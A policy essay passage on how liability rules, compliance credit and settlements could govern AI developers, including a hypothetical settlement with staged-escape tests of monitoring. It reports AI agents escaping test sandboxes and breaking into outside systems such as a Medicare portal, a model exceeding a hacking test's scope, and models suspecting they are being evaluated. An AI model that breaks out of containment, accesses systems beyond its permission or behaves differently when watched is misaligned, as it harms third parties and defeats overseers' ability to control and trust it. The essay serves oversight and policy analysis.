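Article 101 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to take into account any commitments a company made in a code of practice when setting fines for makers of general-purpose models. The code was published in July 2025, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework. But the Act doesn't specify how much a commitment should reduce a fine, so a developer can't compare the credit with the cost of the work. The Act also refers only to commitments made, so the Commission will have to decide how much to discount those a company didn't keep.

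Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids a short list of intentional acts, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company escapes all liability if it discovers its own violation through means such as adversarial testing, or through an internal review if it substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This removes the penalty that Arlen and Kraakman identified for companies that look for their own violations. But the company does not have to tell anyone what it found, and no outsider checks its testing unless the attorney general brings a case. The list of forbidden acts also does not include a break-in by an AI agent.

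Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards, certify the developers that meet them and audit each developer once a year. In exchange, certified developers would be immune from civil claims over harm that customers cause by misusing the developers' models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew their certificate.

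Ball compares advanced AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the swindler used its lines, and Ball thinks AI will have so many uses that, without similar protection, developers could face claims over almost anything people do. The comparison is weaker for dangerous abilities that a developer can detect and block before release, for example by training a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon. A phone company can't design its telephones to block fraud in this way.

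Competing private bodies might attract developers by being lenient. Ball would let the commission revoke a lax body's license, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified and so give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. But if one body had certified three of the leading developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The government might hesitate to do that, as it hesitated to convict Boeing.

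The safe harbor proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would protect researchers and auditors who examine models in good faith and follow established practices. For developers, the paper proposes other incentives to accept audits, such as requiring audits for government contracts.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What it forgives | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that make commitments in the code of practice | An unspecified part of a fine | The European Commission |
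| Texas law | Companies that discover their own violation in an approved way | All liability under that law | The attorney general, if there is a case |
| Ball | Developers with a private certificate | Civil claims over customers' misuse | Private bodies that a government commission licenses |
| Brundage and colleagues | Good-faith auditors and safety researchers | Liability for their auditing or research | Not specified, but they also propose a body to oversee auditors |

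None of these would have helped OpenAI much after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball leaves developers liable for harm from their own internal use, and gives the example of a model that escapes its test environment and commits fraud. A credit for containing internal models would have to come from somewhere else, such as a settlement.

### A settlement after a break-in

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue is testing an unreleased model. An agent gets out of the test environment and spends three days copying files from a medical supplier's servers. The developer discovers this on the fifth day and reports it on the seventh.

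Suppose also that Congress has made developers liable for such acts regardless of what their staff knew, as the SAFE AI Act would. The penalty is $600 million, but because the developer reported the break-in and cooperated, it pays $300 million now and prosecutors suspend the rest. The payment gives it a reason to ask whether the test was worth the risk. Without such a law, a state could put similar terms into a civil settlement.

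| Term | What the developer must do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Search the logs of every agent run within 14 days, and notify the victim and the government within 72 hours of the first evidence of unauthorized access | $1 million for each day late |
| Tests | Pass an independent containment test before staff use a new model as an agent, and undergo 60 staged escapes a year | It can't use the model until it passes, or until it fixes the fault that a staged escape exposed |
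| Outside access | Give evaluators chosen by the government the same access as senior safety staff | $1 million for each day it withholds access |
| Halts | Stop a training or test run when the evaluators order it, for up to 14 days unless a judge extends the halt | The suspended $300 million |
| Honesty | Make no false statements to evaluators or officials, and delete no logs | The suspended $300 million |
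| Duration | Keep to these terms for two years, or until three new models have passed the containment test if that takes longer, up to four years | |

Most of the triggers are questions of fact, like Ericsson's breach, rather than of judgment, like Boeing's. The government can realistically impose the smaller daily penalties, just as the Federal Aviation Administration limited Boeing's production.

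Another escape would not in itself break the agreement, but the developer would have to report it, fix the cause and pass the containment test again. If an escape did break the agreement, the developer would have a strong reason to avoid finding one.

The staged escapes test the developer's monitoring. Evaluators could stage one by inserting into the system, without warning, a recording of an agent leaving its sandbox. A monitoring system that missed one escape in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60 staged escapes. The test works only if the staged escapes resemble real ones, so the evaluators would have to keep changing them.

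The government could choose among several kinds of evaluator. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares accounting firms, consultants, law firms and specialists in testing AI or security. Its most thorough option pairs a large accounting firm with technical experts. The accountants would know how to sample records, and the experts could judge the quality of the tests.

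Homewood and colleagues also distinguish between checking whether a company follows its safety framework and checking whether the framework is adequate. A developer whose framework promised little could easily pass the first check. The settlement therefore sets its own tests instead of relying on the developer's framework.

Outside evaluators also create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found that 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 originated with third parties. They suggest vetting the evaluators, recording which files they open and making them read the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

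### Whether the developer would obey a halt

OpenAI already has the technical means to halt a run. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the settlement, someone outside the company could give that order.

The $300 million penalty may be too small to make the developer comply. Suppose its next model would raise revenue by 20%, or about $11 million a day. A 14-day halt would cost it about $153 million, so obeying the order would save money only if the developer thought it had more than a 51% chance of paying the penalty for ignoring it. A 60-day halt would cost about $660 million, so ignoring the order would save money even if the penalty were certain.

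A larger suspended penalty would help deter the developer from disobeying a halt. The government could also make disobedience pointless by having a judge forbid the release of any model trained in defiance of the halt. The developer would lose more from that order when the model was more valuable, which is also when the developer would be most tempted to ignore the evaluators.

Evaluators might also use the power too often, because they would be blamed for a disaster but would not bear the cost of a delay. The 14-day limit means they would have to persuade a judge to allow a longer halt.

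### The Medicare breach as a test of the disclosure rule

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government told reporters that no personal information had been accessed, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach.

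Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in parliament. The agent entered the portal on June 19, Australian time. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

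The reporting periods in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start only when a developer discovers or confirms an incident. So even if those laws had covered the Medicare breach, they would not have penalized OpenAI for taking up to 54 days to find it.

The settlement sets a separate deadline for searching the logs, which for OpenAI would have been July 3. If it had found the breach that day, it would have had to report it by July 6. The actual email came 66 days later. At $1 million a day, OpenAI would have owed about $40 million for the late search and $26 million for the late notice. The $66 million total is only a little more than a day's revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, but it is probably many times the cost of searching the logs.

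Those searches would have to cover every run, including those that staff believe had no internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, using its own model to review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no others of similar severity.

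A search on that scale would be impossible with human readers but is now feasible with AI. The prospect of an outside review was also useful, because it led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts before the review started.

The Medicare case also shows why the agreement must specify who receives the notice and what it contains. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Information Age reports that staff first saw it about 36 hours later, and that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of it for nine days. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on September 22.

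OpenAI was responsible for only part of that delay, since it offered a briefing in its first email and Services Australia took days to pass the news on. A better rule would require the developer to contact a named official, state plainly that its agent had entered the system and provide the relevant logs. The developer would meet the deadline once the official acknowledged the notice. Some early notices would be wrong, so the developer should be able to correct them without penalty.

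Without a rule, OpenAI might have had little financial reason to report the breach. Australian security agencies had not detected it, and after OpenAI disclosed it, the government opened an inquiry that will examine whether the company could be criminally charged. When outside discovery is that unlikely, only a very large credit gives a company a financial reason to disclose. OpenAI reported anyway, but it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies disclose more after recent enforcement.

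### What outside reviews have found

An evaluator's favorable conclusion can be a poor reason to give a developer credit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

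A prosecutor who asked only whether an independent reviewer thought the risk was low might have given Anthropic full credit. Little of that credit would have been due to Anthropic's safeguards, and it might not be justified for the next, more capable model.

METR (2026) had reached a similar result in May when it examined Anthropic's argument that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Credit should therefore depend on whether controls work, which the staged escapes measure, rather than on a general judgment about risk.

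These reviews also differed in what the reviewers could see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked its publication but removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October six METR evaluators received access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

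The arrangement improved access more than it improved publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published an unwelcome finding at the same time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Under a settlement, the government should receive the unredacted report, just as prosecutors receive unredacted reports from corporate monitors.

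Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but friendships can also affect judgment.

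METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it can criticize the company, but not that it could stop the company from doing something. A settlement could give evaluators legal authority that the company couldn't revoke, but it couldn't quickly create a large supply of experts without friends in the industry. The government could reduce this problem by using two evaluation organizations and rotating them.

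### Models that suspect a test

A developer's honest tests can still mislead evaluators, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

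A model that considers the possibility does not necessarily change its behavior, but if evaluators can't tell whether it did, a good score is weak evidence for granting credit. The settlement's tests are less affected by this problem because they check the monitoring and the sandbox. A recorded escape doesn't depend on what the model believes, and evaluators can try to break out of a sandbox themselves.

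The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for developers and has been preparing to work inside those companies, so it would benefit from this recommendation. But the argument is sound, because one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

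Outside testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does routinely. A settlement should therefore hold evaluators to the same containment and disclosure rules, and state who is responsible when their setup fails.

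### Pauses, safety cases and promises

A delayed model is better evidence of real safety work than a document, because a delay costs the developer money. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after tests showed it had become significantly better at hacking and programming. On August 18, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

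These pauses probably cost OpenAI a good deal. But all of them followed the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was facing investigations, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. A prosecutor should give OpenAI some credit for the pauses and ask what had changed by the time training restarted. A pause that ended after an outsider tested the repaired sandbox would deserve more credit than one that ended on a planned date.

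OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This process could work well, but a company that judges its own argument can persuade itself that the model is safe enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Anthropic's revised safety framework, which he thinks lets the company decide what counts as a good argument. Evaluators could ask how many safety cases reviewers have rejected and how long those rejections delayed a model. If reviewers have never rejected one, evaluators should look closely at the weakest case they approved.

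Both sides of the argument can cite Anthropic's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Amodei listed steps that had been commercially costly, including strict filters on biology questions. Mowshowitz's summary of the list also includes delaying the Mythos model. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic's revised framework no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. He also criticized a separate compliance framework that places no binding limits on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

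Anthropic may have made expensive decisions for safety while reducing the number of promises that anyone could enforce. Having fewer enforceable promises would be a serious problem for compliance credit, because a law such as SB 53 can hold a developer only to the commitments in its published framework. Prosecutors could respond by giving credit only for commitments that meet a minimum standard set by someone other than the developer.

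### What makes AI developers easier or harder to supervise

There are few leading developers, so a government could supervise them all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Chinese prosecutors, by contrast, had to handle thousands of compliance cases.

AI agents also leave better records than most employees. A manager can arrange a bribe over dinner without leaving a record, but a developer can store every command an agent runs and much of its written reasoning. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents could be reconstructed in detail months later. This advantage lasts only as long as developers keep complete logs and the reasoning in them reflects what the agents are doing.

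There is less agreement about what evaluators should measure. A bribe is illegal whatever its size, but nobody has established how many escapes, or what chance of a catastrophe, a developer's practices could allow and still be acceptable. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, say that the top two aren't yet feasible, and set the second as the near-term goal for leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so at the second level evaluators would still have to trust some of what a company told them.

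Deferred prosecution agreements also typically last three years, and AI models change faster than that. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6. By August, its report concentrated on Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", and in November the company released Mythos 5.2. An agreement that named specific tests in February could have been out of date within the year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuous monitoring, with new reviews after major changes.

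The hypothetical settlement handles this by applying to the company and requiring a containment test for each new model. METR (2026) likewise considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than checks on one model at release. The evaluators would need permission to update the tests, and the developer would need a way to appeal an update that required much more than it had agreed to.

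Lawsuits are another obstacle, because a developer that lets evaluators see everything creates a record that states, victims and shareholders could use against it. California is already suing OpenAI over its safety practices, so an evaluator's list of weaknesses could become evidence in a later case. To avoid this, the developer might limit what evaluators see, or its staff might stop writing things down.

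The law could protect part of that record. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault in a sandbox, and the developer fixes it within 30 days. A limited privilege could prevent anyone from using the evaluator's report to seek penalties over the fault. The original logs would remain available, and the privilege would end if the developer ignored the finding or if someone was harmed. This privilege would cover less than the environmental audit privileges that Arlen and Kraakman doubted, but it would also reassure the developer less. Brundage and colleagues want any safe harbor for auditing to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

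The small number of developers also makes each one harder to punish. If a government halted one company's training for months, competitors would gain, possibly including some in other countries. Ball writes that "every month matters" in AI competition with China, and officials who agree would be reluctant to order a long halt. The government's dependence on Boeing may have had a similar effect. Smaller penalties that apply automatically would help because officials would not have to make a new political decision each time.

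### Licensing and direct rules instead

A government could avoid most of these bargains by requiring safe practices from the start. Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show that it could contain a model before training or releasing it. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would do part of this by requiring approval before an advanced model is released.

The case for licensing is strong where an accident could do more harm than a company can pay for, the problem Shavell described. Licensing applies to all developers before anyone is hurt, whereas a settlement comes after an offense and binds only one developer, so competitors with the same weak sandbox can keep using it. Licensing also doesn't require prosecutors to prove what a company's staff knew.

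Ball replies that a central regulator would be too slow and too exposed to political pressure to keep up with AI. He prefers competing private bodies because they could experiment with different standards and hire specialists more easily. These advantages matter for judging technical tests, but they are weaker reasons to make participation voluntary, because the developers with the poorest safety practices would have the most to lose from an audit and could decline it.

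An official who issues licenses would still have to judge whether a safety program is real, and would have to rely on the same tests, logs and evaluators as a prosecutor who grants credit. Boeing needed the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX, but two Boeing pilots deceived the agency. A regulator could also find it as hard to refuse a license to an important developer as prosecutors find it to convict one.

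A developer that might lose its license would also have a strong reason to hide an escape, so some leniency for prompt disclosure would be useful even under a licensing system. A regulator could promise not to suspend the license of a developer that reported an escape within 72 hours and fixed the cause, while keeping the power to suspend the license of one that concealed an escape.

Before offering leniency, a legislature could set direct rules without creating a full licensing system. It could require every leading developer to keep complete logs, search them on schedule, report unauthorized access and admit evaluators the developer can't dismiss. Each duty is narrow enough to check, and a violation would carry a penalty even if no one had been harmed. Leniency would then serve more clearly to reward a developer for reporting what the required searches found and for making repairs that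 go beyond the minimum.
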